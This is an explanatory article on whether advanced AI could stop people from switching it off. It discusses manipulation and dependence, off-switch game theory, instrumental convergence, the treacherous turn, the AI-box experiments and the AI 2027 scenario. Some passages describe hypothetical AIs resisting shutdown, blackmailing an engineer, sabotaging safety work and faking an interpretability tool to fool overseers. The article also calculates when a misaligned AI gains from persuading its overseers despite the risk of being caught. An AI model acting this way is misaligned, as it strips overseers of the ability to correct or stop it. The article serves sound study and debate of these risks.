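# Could advanced AI keep people from stopping it? Manipulation, dependence and the loss of human control

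## What the claim says, and what it would mean to be unable to stop an AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a sufficiently advanced AI system would leave people unable to stop it, or to stop the development of more capable systems after it. Either the system would influence people to let it run, or people would come to rely on it so heavily that they could not bear to give it up. This claim is a forecast, and is part of a wider debate about loss of control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement from August 2026, reports growing evidence that AI systems can act in ways that undermine human control, but judges that they are not yet capable enough for people to lose it.

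The obvious answer to the claim, that people can always pull the plug, is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would happen if machines came to think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, humanity would feel "greatly humbled". He still saw a danger, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

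Someone can turn off the power at a strategic moment only if they recognise the moment and are free to act on it. People who make the claim doubt that anyone would meet both conditions.

### Two versions of the claim

In one version of the claim, an AI influences people so that they do not stop it. It might hide a fault from the engineers who supervise it, win the affection of users who then protest against its withdrawal, or threaten an official. Writers who expect this usually argue that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to protect itself whatever its makers wanted from it.

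In the other version, no AI has to do any of this. Hospitals, banks and ministries hand over one task after another to AI, and the people who used to do the work retire or forget how. People can still switch the AI off, but by then doing so would cause more disruption than anyone could accept.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, makes a similar distinction. In "active" loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In "passive" loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) attributes the passive kind to competitive pressure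 and strong trust in AI systems' decisions.

The match with the two versions of the claim is close but not exact. An AI that copied itself to a computer abroad would actively undermine control without changing anyone's mind. Dependence does not require opacity, since a hospital might fully understand its scheduling system and still be unable to run the wards without it. Evidence about one version also has little bearing on the other. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence in 19 recent studies, but they looked only at active loss of control, so their grades are not evidence for or against a slow slide into dependence.

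The harm to the person also differs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes autonomy as involving authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation) and agency (the ability and freedom to act on one's choices). Someone whom an AI has tricked into leaving it on has lost authenticity, while someone who wants it off but cannot bear the consequences of turning it off has lost agency.

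### Influence on the person at the switch

Suppose an engineer must decide tonight whether to switch off an AI system that schedules a hospital's operations, and the system can send the engineer messages. The system could influence the decision in several ways.

- Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. The system points out, truthfully, that forty patients expect surgery in the morning and that the staff have no other copy of the list.
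- Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting round a person's reasoning. The system has picked up that the engineer dreads blame, and it keeps coming back to what colleagues will think of whoever caused the delay.
- Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The system reports that the backup scheduler has failed, when the backup is working.
- Coercion changes the choice itself by threatening or imposing costs. The system warns that it will publish the engineer's private messages if anyone shuts it down.

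Researchers define persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes manipulation as a harmful part of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation, but treats coercion as separate because it restricts a person's options. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies how AI agents (systems that take many steps towards a goal with little human direction) influence one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as separate processes. It uses "persuasion" only for information, arguments and framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. It also notes that the processes combine. A threat may work better with a justification for giving in, and a lie can make a threat look inescapable. For example, an engineer who believes that the backup has failed is less able to resist the blackmail.

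Concealment is important in most accounts of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates coercion, which is overt, from manipulation, which is covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) regards manipulation as most dangerous when the target does not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. This matters for shutdown because an engineer who is threatened knows that something is wrong and can call for help, while one who is manipulated may believe that nothing is wrong.

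Intent is harder to settle. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no consensus definition of manipulation and shows that the proposed definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It concludes that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. For example, a chatbot whose training rewarded long conversations might make lonely users feel guilty for leaving, though its makers never asked for that. Its behaviour alone may not show whether it "intends" anything. This plainly counts as manipulation if exploiting a weakness is enough, but the case is doubtful if manipulation requires intent.

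Not every successful appeal to an engineer is sinister. If the forty patients are real and the engineer leaves the system on for their sake, the engineer has weighed a good reason and can still switch it off tomorrow. So an experiment that only counts how many people change their minds measures persuasion, and it takes a further test to show whether the method was manipulative.

### Losing control

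Researchers define loss of control in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term only for advanced AI systems that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A runaway program that engineers halt by the morning would not meet that definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the definitions in use and found no common one. Some researchers appear to tie the danger to AI that is more intelligent than humans, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", and other definitions mention oversight but not control. Based on the survey, Uuk and colleagues set out three grades: "deviation", where the damage is small and easy to interrupt; "bounded" loss of control, where it is severe but people can still interrupt it; and "strict" loss of control,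 where it is severe and hard to interrupt.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which could happen while the off switch still works. For the question of stopping AI, it is more useful to define it narrowly as a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop AI systems, whether or not an AI sought that outcome. Such a state need not arrive suddenly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick and overt takeover with threats and weaknesses that accumulate until some event triggers the loss of control. It also mentions the idea of "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its controllers.

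All these definitions start from the AI, whereas *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from people. It defines control as their ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reach them reliably, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. The sunrise does not count as something people control, because it happens anyway. Winning the lottery does not count either, because no method short of cheating achieves it reliably.

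Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of their organisation must not work against one another. To keep the power to halt an AI, a government must therefore notice trouble in time, reach a decision, have the staff and legal powers to carry it out, and be able to count on its agencies and contractors to cooperate. Manipulation would mostly weaken its ability to notice trouble and reach a decision. Dependence would make changing course too disruptive.

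Chin and colleagues also conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In one of their examples, people flood courts with AI-generated fake evidence, which is easy to make but hard to check. Judges may then lose the ability to establish facts, even though no AI system has acquired power over a court.

This definition is so broad that loss of control becomes commonplace. The paper counts a person missing a train and a government losing an election as examples. It accepts this breadth and focuses on whether a failure is recoverable. That seems right, but it means that "loss of control" in this sense is no cause for alarm until somebody shows that recovery is no longer possible.

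### Four ways to halt an AI

Control is also relative to who has it and at what level, and "stop" can refer to any of four acts.

The smallest way to stop an AI is to switch off a running system, which an operator does by ending a program on computers it has access to. Withdrawing a model from service cuts off every customer, including those who have built products on it, and a developer cannot fully withdraw a model it has let others download. A developer that declines to train a successor leaves today's systems running but does not make a more capable one. Stopping development across the field requires every capable developer to hold back together, or governments to make them.

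People could lose one of these powers and keep others. A firm may be able to switch off each of its own models but be unable to stop AI development as a whole, because its rivals would carry on. Conversely, governments might agree to end the training of new models and then find that an existing one has become too useful to withdraw.

Chin and colleagues illustrate the general point with the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had flooded only four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably kept the ship. It flooded five, and the ship sank. Even then, most passengers would probably have survived with enough lifeboats and a timely evacuation. Whether a failure at one level spreads upwards depends on what else is in place, so if one company could not shut down one system, we still would not know whether humanity could stop AI.

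"Unable" can mean different things. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that has bought an AI system at great expense and later wants something different from it. The cost of replacing the system may deter the organisation, or a shutdown may be practically impossible because the system runs by itself somewhere far away or on a blockchain, a record-keeping network spread over many computers with no central switch.

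Only practical impossibility is strictly an inability, and the dependence version of the claim rests largely on what people would lose by stopping the AI. Here, users depend on an AI system when giving it up would cause a greater loss than they are able or willing to bear. A bank that keeps its AI to protect a quarter's profit is unwilling to bear the loss, and a regulator could overrule it. But if some of a hospital's patients would die by morning without its AI, the hospital is unable to bear the loss, and no regulator could change that with an order.

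### Whether people lose what AI gains

People may be able to lose control without an AI gaining it. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that an AI can also gain power without people losing theirs. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asks what would follow for humans.

AI could disempower people in three ways. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. The power must be illegitimate because a good basketball coach has power over a team without disempowering it. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One kind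 can occur without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, so humanity has no say in most of what civilisation becomes.

"Power" can mean power over others or the power to do things. Power over others comes at their expense when it is illegitimate, but the power to do things need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth, while other people gain years of health in which to do more. Bales shows that people confuse these two meanings when they argue that humans will lose power because AI will gain it and one party's gain is another's loss. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern the power to do things, because money and technology help with nearly any goal. Concluding that humans would be disempowered requires a further argument.

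In one of the steps that Bales considers, a system that wants to keep its power to do things has some reason to seek power over people, because people who act freely might shut it down or build a rival. But this reason applies only to systems within a limited range of ability. A weak system could not control people, and an extremely strong one might have little to fear from them and no use for their labour. Force is also risky, since it invites the shutdown attempt the system wants to prevent, and peaceful trade might serve it better.

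Manipulation fits this picture less well than violence does. Bales allows that AI systems could use economic means and social manipulation to gain power over people without force, and notes that shaping what people believe and want is itself a way of exercising power. But Bales does not develop this case, which is central to much of the claim about manipulation. On radical disempowerment as a whole, Bales finds the arguments for its strongest premises speculative and the question unsettled.

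Writers on this claim hold four views. Some expect a capable AI to influence people so that they do not stop it. Others expect people to become unable to stop AI without any AI intending it. A third group doubts both and expects people to keep the power to stop AI. A fourth thinks that giving up that power could be right, which is partly a question of values. The rest of the disagreement is about facts: how well AI systems change people's minds, whether they try to avoid shutdown, whether people come to depend on them too much to give them up, and whether a government or a company could stop a system already in wide use.

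## The view that a capable AI would work on people to avoid being stopped

The argument for this view is that an AI with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, but people can switch it off. The AI could therefore try to keep running by changing what those people believe or want. This can take few resources, because it requires only a way to send them messages.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the first step well known with the example of a chess robot. *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), the text of a conference talk, warns that such a robot "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take great care. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why, using a robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. That aim doesn't mention survival, but the robot can't win games once it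 is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its aim counts against murder.

On this view, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that an AI pursues because it helps to reach other goals. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), generalises this as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Survival is one example. Another is keeping one's goals unchanged, because an agent will stop working towards its present goals if someone rewrites them. If the thesis is right, people can predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goals. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes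 Omohundro's word for these goals, "drives", because an agent can have a reason to do something without having a drive to do it, as when people file tax returns.

Omohundro (2016) writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the logic is short enough for a nine-year-old to follow, having tried it on a nephew. He also reports that some adults at his lectures stood up, red-faced, and shouted in response.

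### Goals without a survival instinct

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, objected in a 2015 interview that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. Animals fear death because evolution favoured those that did, and a chess program has not gone through any similar selection.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, answer this objection with a line from Stuart Russell, a co-author: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot completely indifferent to life and death fails to deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way. Bostrom agrees that designers could build an AI that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, but he expects that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, it would still care about survival as a means to its goals.

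This reply shows that an AI could have a reason to stay on without having a survival instinct, but not that future AI systems will have goals that give them such a reason. Bostrom's version assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, and a system whose only goal is to answer the current question has nothing to gain from still running tomorrow. A system with long-range goals may also have other goals that give it reason to allow shutdown. Omohundro himself describes the drives as tendencies that an AI will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, and designers can try to contradict them, for instance by training the AI to accept shutdown. Much of the disagreement is about whether such training would still work in a very capable system.

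In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to test the convergence thesis. He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random, and found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and keeping its options open. He did not find a general bias towards survival, and he thinks his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence (an AI much more capable than the best people in nearly every field). The bias towards keeping present desires still matters for control, because retraining is one of the main ways to correct an AI. But developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, so it is unclear how far these results apply to systems trained for particular purposes.

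Bostrom points out that a program can copy itself exactly, so it may not need any particular copy to survive as long as something with the same goals does. Such an AI might accept its own shutdown and still try to prevent people from halting the development of its successors.

### When a robot would leave its switch alone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game to work out when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot moves first. It can carry out a planned action at once, bypassing the person by whatever means, which would include talking them out of interfering. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this uncertainty as a random draw by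 "Nature" before play begins. The person knows the result, but the robot has only probabilities.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot waits.

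Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and E is the average over what the robot believes. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. They prove that if the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure of itself gains a little from a check that would catch the remaining 1%.

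Real people make mistakes. The table adds a person who makes the wrong decision one time in ten, and a robot that is certain the action is worth +10.

| What the robot believes | How often the person errs | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | Never | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | One time in ten | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
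| Certain of +10 | Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain of +10 | One time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The uncertain robot still waits for a fallible person, because waiting has an expected payoff of 4.6, which is better than 0. The certain robot acts without permission because, as far as it can tell, the person can only get in the way, and waiting lowers its expected payoff by 1. With these payoffs and a person who errs one time in ten, the robot prefers to act without permission once it is more than about 95% sure that the action is good.

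People would sometimes want an AI to prevent someone from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident AI would treat competent adults the same way.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version of the game in which the person communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what the person wants. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the more actions a robot can choose from, the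 more usefulness it loses for the same incentive to wait.

In this game, a robot that is unsure whether its action is good would usually defeat its own purpose by manipulating the person. Waiting is valuable because the person's decision helps the robot find out. If the robot talked the person into saying yes every time, waiting would be worth −2, the same as acting at once. So an AI that wants to serve people, and knows it may be wrong about how, has a reason to keep them well informed.

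The result is limited to a game with a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out whether the action is good and then decide. The assumption that matters most for the view discussed here is that the robot is trying to help the person.

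### An AI with other goals

Suppose an AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or users intended, and that it values running at 10 points and being off at 0. If it does nothing to influence people, they will stop it half the time, so it can expect 5 points. If persuasion uses resources it values at 1 point and raises its chance of running to 90%, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points, so it has a reason to persuade them. Making the AI less sure of what people want would not remove that reason, because it is not trying to give them what they want.

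This calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose that people notice the attempt with probability *q*, and always shut the AI down when they do. Persuasion is then worth 9 × (1 − *q*) − 1, which equals 5 when *q* is one third. If people are more likely than that to notice, the AI does better by not attempting it. Good oversight can therefore deter a misaligned AI without changing its goals, but only while the AI believes it is likely enough to get caught.

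Nick Bostrom's best-known argument describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because resistance would fail, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with a story. In the story, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better and better, so they let it out.

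The researchers mistakenly treat good behaviour under supervision as evidence of good goals. An AI that shared their goals would pass the tests, but so would one that was waiting for a chance to pursue different goals. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test, because a clean record is only weak evidence against it. However, unless AI becomes skilled at deception suddenly, some systems will probably try to deceive their overseers before they are good at it, and people would have a chance to catch them.

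In one version of the treacherous turn, an AI lets people switch it off but still influences whether they build its successor. Bostrom imagines an AI that expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure believe they have learned something and trust the next system more.

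### How persuasive an AI would have to be

An AI with a reason to influence people also needs the ability to do so. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful for a takeover, in which AI systems seize enough power to decide humanity's future. They include social manipulation, strategy, hacking and technology research. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and encourage people to do what it wants. An AI that lacked this skill but was good at AI research could develop it.

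Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI might need much less skill than that to stop a few engineers from pressing a switch. But greater intelligence may not bring a matching increase in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the summary, points out that animal brains grew greatly before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a supercomputer and people to be like the gap between people and mice, while Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

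Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the most prominent scientist to say that AI will talk people out of switching it off. In October 2023 an interviewer on the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked him why people could not just turn off a malevolent system. Hinton replied that such systems could manipulate people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from the works of Machiavelli. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 he suggested that AI might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy.

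The comparison is vivid but assumes what it is meant to support, namely that the gap in ability will be that large and will carry over to persuasion. An adult also has advantages over a child that have little to do with intelligence, such as size, authority and possession of the candy. Even with these advantages, adults often fail to persuade a three-year-old to put on a coat. Unlike the child, developers dealing with an AI can read its messages in advance, ask a specialist for advice or hand the decision to a committee, though they might not do so.

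Experiments on how well current AI systems change people's minds can test only the early part of Hinton's forecast. In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to test the later part by playing the AI himself.

Yudkowsky wanted to challenge the idea that people could keep a dangerous AI in a "box", a sealed computer whose only link to the outside is a text channel to one person. He thought that an AI smarter than any human would persuade that person to let it out. His opponents replied that they could always say no. In the experiment, Yudkowsky played the AI and talked with a "gatekeeper" in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

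He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out.

Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games, which he said he had followed in both of his own. The person playing the AI may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count, because the decision must be voluntary. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he expected people who read the winning argument to decide that it would not have worked on them.

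He later played three more games for much larger stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who lost the first of these games had intended not to care about the money, and still thought afterwards that boxing an AI could be worthwhile.

These games prove very little. There were only five, all with the same person playing the AI. The first two gatekeepers were already interested in the question, and the secrecy rule prevents anyone else from checking what persuaded them. They also knew that no AI would escape if they gave in. The AI player's two later defeats suggest that a person with a real reason to hold out can do so. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, the games show that typed messages from another person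 can persuade someone who had firmly resolved to keep the box shut to open it.

Yudkowsky's task in the AI-box experiments was harder than that of an AI trying to avoid shutdown. The gatekeeper could win by doing nothing, so Yudkowsky had to persuade him to act. An engineer who does nothing leaves the AI running, so the AI only has to produce doubt or delay.

A real AI might also get many more attempts. If one conversation in a hundred succeeded, an AI that approached a hundred people independently would have a 63% chance of persuading at least one. This is a serious problem if any one of them can release it, but much less serious if several people must agree or if the first person to notice an attempt can shut the system down.

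### A scenario in which nobody stops the AI

A persuasive AI would also have to get past companies and governments, which have more ways to notice a problem than one person does. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes in detail how this might happen. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings. They said they aimed to predict accurately, but also called the task impossible. They thought human-level AI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

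In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4 by September 2027. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. As a result, Agent-4 wants to succeed and to push AI research forward, and treats its makers' rules as an annoyance. It plans to design the next system, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain will trust it with that work as long as it appears loyal, so it does not try to escape from the data centre.

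OpenBrain then catches Agent-4. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Tools that look inside the model show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. People then have several chances to stop it.

| When | What people could do | Why they do not |
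|---|---|---|
| September | OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3, as its safety team asks. | The evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. |
| October | After a leak to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives could end internal use of Agent-4. | The committee votes 6–4 to continue. It hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up the American lead. |
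| After the vote | OpenBrain could halt work on Agent-5 when weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's lies. | Quick fixes have made the earlier warning signs disappear. Agent-4 pretends that its research is too complicated to explain, and the company ignores the safety team's memos. |
| November | The committee could refuse to give Agent-5 more autonomy. | Agent-5 controls which evidence the committee sees. It has built a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which always reports that its own are harmless. |
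| November | The President could accept China's offer of a treaty to pause development. | OpenBrain's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President agrees. |

By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are talking directly to Agent-5 through charming video avatars. In this ending, AI eventually kills almost everyone.

Persuasion plays a smaller part in the story than readers might expect. In September and October, Agent-4 keeps running because of rivalry with China and doubt about the evidence. No AI sets out to manage the committee until November, and *AI 2027* remarks that this is not particularly difficult, because the committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine. Much of the story could still be believable to someone who doubts that AI will ever be superhumanly persuasive, but most of it should be less believable to someone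 who doubts that the race would be so close or that leaders would take such risks to win it.

The story also depends on all five decisions favoring the AI. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, all five would favor it about a third of the time. But the decisions are not independent, because the same rivalry influences most of them. If each still had an 80% chance, the combined chance would therefore probably be higher than a third. Even so, a single decision to stop, if made early enough, might have been sufficient.

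That is roughly what happens in the other ending. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the same team's blog. The two endings start from roughly the same premises.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a similar concession about the scenario in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website, says that a sufficiently paranoid company would see the warning signs and shut Sable down immediately. The company might then try a few other clever plans, see more warning signs and give up until the science had matured. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect real companies to be so careful. In both scenarios, people start out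 able to stop the AI and lose that ability through a series of choices.

### Recent forms of the view

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now holds one of the most pessimistic positions in the field. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. It also expects such a system to keep the speed advantage of computers, whose transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. If so, an AI talking with an engineer could consider a great many replies while the engineer was reading its previous one.

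MIRI believes that people would be unable to stop a superintelligence once it existed, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe by preventing anyone from building one. Others who share the concern are less certain of the outcome. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as saying, in April 2024, that he himself put the existential threat at more than 50%.

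The heads of AI companies have also issued warnings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 12 September 2026 that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. Two months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Veiga (2026), who reports Amodei's warning in the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, found no consensus among experts on how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one could come.

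Amodei's warning deserves attention because he runs a frontier AI company and sees systems that outsiders do not. But it concerns agents that spread from computer to computer, and is not evidence that AI will talk people out of stopping it. His time frame was six months to a year from September 2026, which means March to September 2027. If no such agents appear in 2027, that would not show that he was wrong, because he spoke of what agents might be able to do if companies failed to act.

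## The view that people become unable to stop AI without any AI intending it

On the second view, people lose the power to stop AI because they come to depend on it, even if the AI always does exactly what its users ask.

### Butler's machines

This argument is older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed most of their machinery, and includes the treatise that persuaded them to do it, "The Book of the Machines". The novel is a satire and the treatise is by a fictional professor, but the idea grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler had published in a New Zealand newspaper and rewrote in 1865.

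The professor fears how fast machines improve compared with animals and plants, not any machine that already exists. People do for machines roughly what natural selection does for living things, because they keep the ones that serve them best, scrap the rest and compete to invent better ones. He answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help by saying that red clover can't reproduce without bees, and nobody concludes that clover doesn't reproduce.

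Meanwhile, people come to need the machines. The professor estimates that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost all its tools, clothes and knowledge of mechanics. His argument doesn't require the machines to have a plan, although he writes that they "serve that they may rule". People who use good machines get ahead of those who refuse them, so each person has a reason to improve the machines, and everyone's reliance on them grows.

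He wants people to act early. He accepts that rebelling against the machines now would cause immense suffering, but expects the suffering to be worse with each generation that waits. He also admits that people could no longer survive the destruction of all machines, so he proposes destroying the ones they can do without and forbidding further progress. After a series of compromises, the Erewhonians settle on scrapping everything invented in the previous 271 years.

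Butler also presents the opposite view, through another Erewhonian writer who regards machines as extra limbs that extend what a person can do. A spade is clearly more like a limb than a master because its owner can put it down, but the professor is worried about machines that nobody can stop using any more.

### Drifting into dependence

Bill Joy, then the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a modern version of the argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He quoted the passage that had troubled him most in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

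The passage supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. If people let those machines make all their own decisions, humanity would be at the machines' mercy. The passage suggests that humanity "might easily permit itself to drift into a position of such dependence" that it would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. It does not predict that people would choose to hand over power or that machines would seize it.

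As society becomes more complex and machines become more intelligent, people gradually let machines make more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually, the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently. At that stage people can't turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, wrote this passage, though Kurzweil names him only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One of them gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target himself. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but felt he had to confront the argument because he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

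The argument is strong because no step requires anyone to be foolish. If a machine makes better decisions about a power grid than people do, it is sensible to let it run the grid. The last step is weaker, because a society could rely on machines to run the grid and still keep a simpler method in reserve, and the passage does not explain why nobody would.

Everyday experience with software also counts against this view. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) sets out a similar argument that AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will give it most decisions and therefore lose control of the future. The main counterargument it lists is that people already own software far superior to them, and this generally does not seem to disempower them. A navigation app picks better routes than most drivers do, but the driver still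 picks the destination. This example doesn't show whether people would keep picking destinations if AI were better at that too.

### Finding out too late

Kaczynski's passage is about people who know what is happening but could not bear the consequences of stopping it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more worried that people would not know in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener rejects the common belief that people can interfere with a machine at any moment because they built it. He thought this belief had led people to dismiss Butler's warning too easily.

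A machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. People may therefore be able to criticise what it does only after criticism has stopped being useful. Wiener compares this with a driver who notices a danger too late to avoid hitting a wall. He also describes locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, people might have a working off switch but "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

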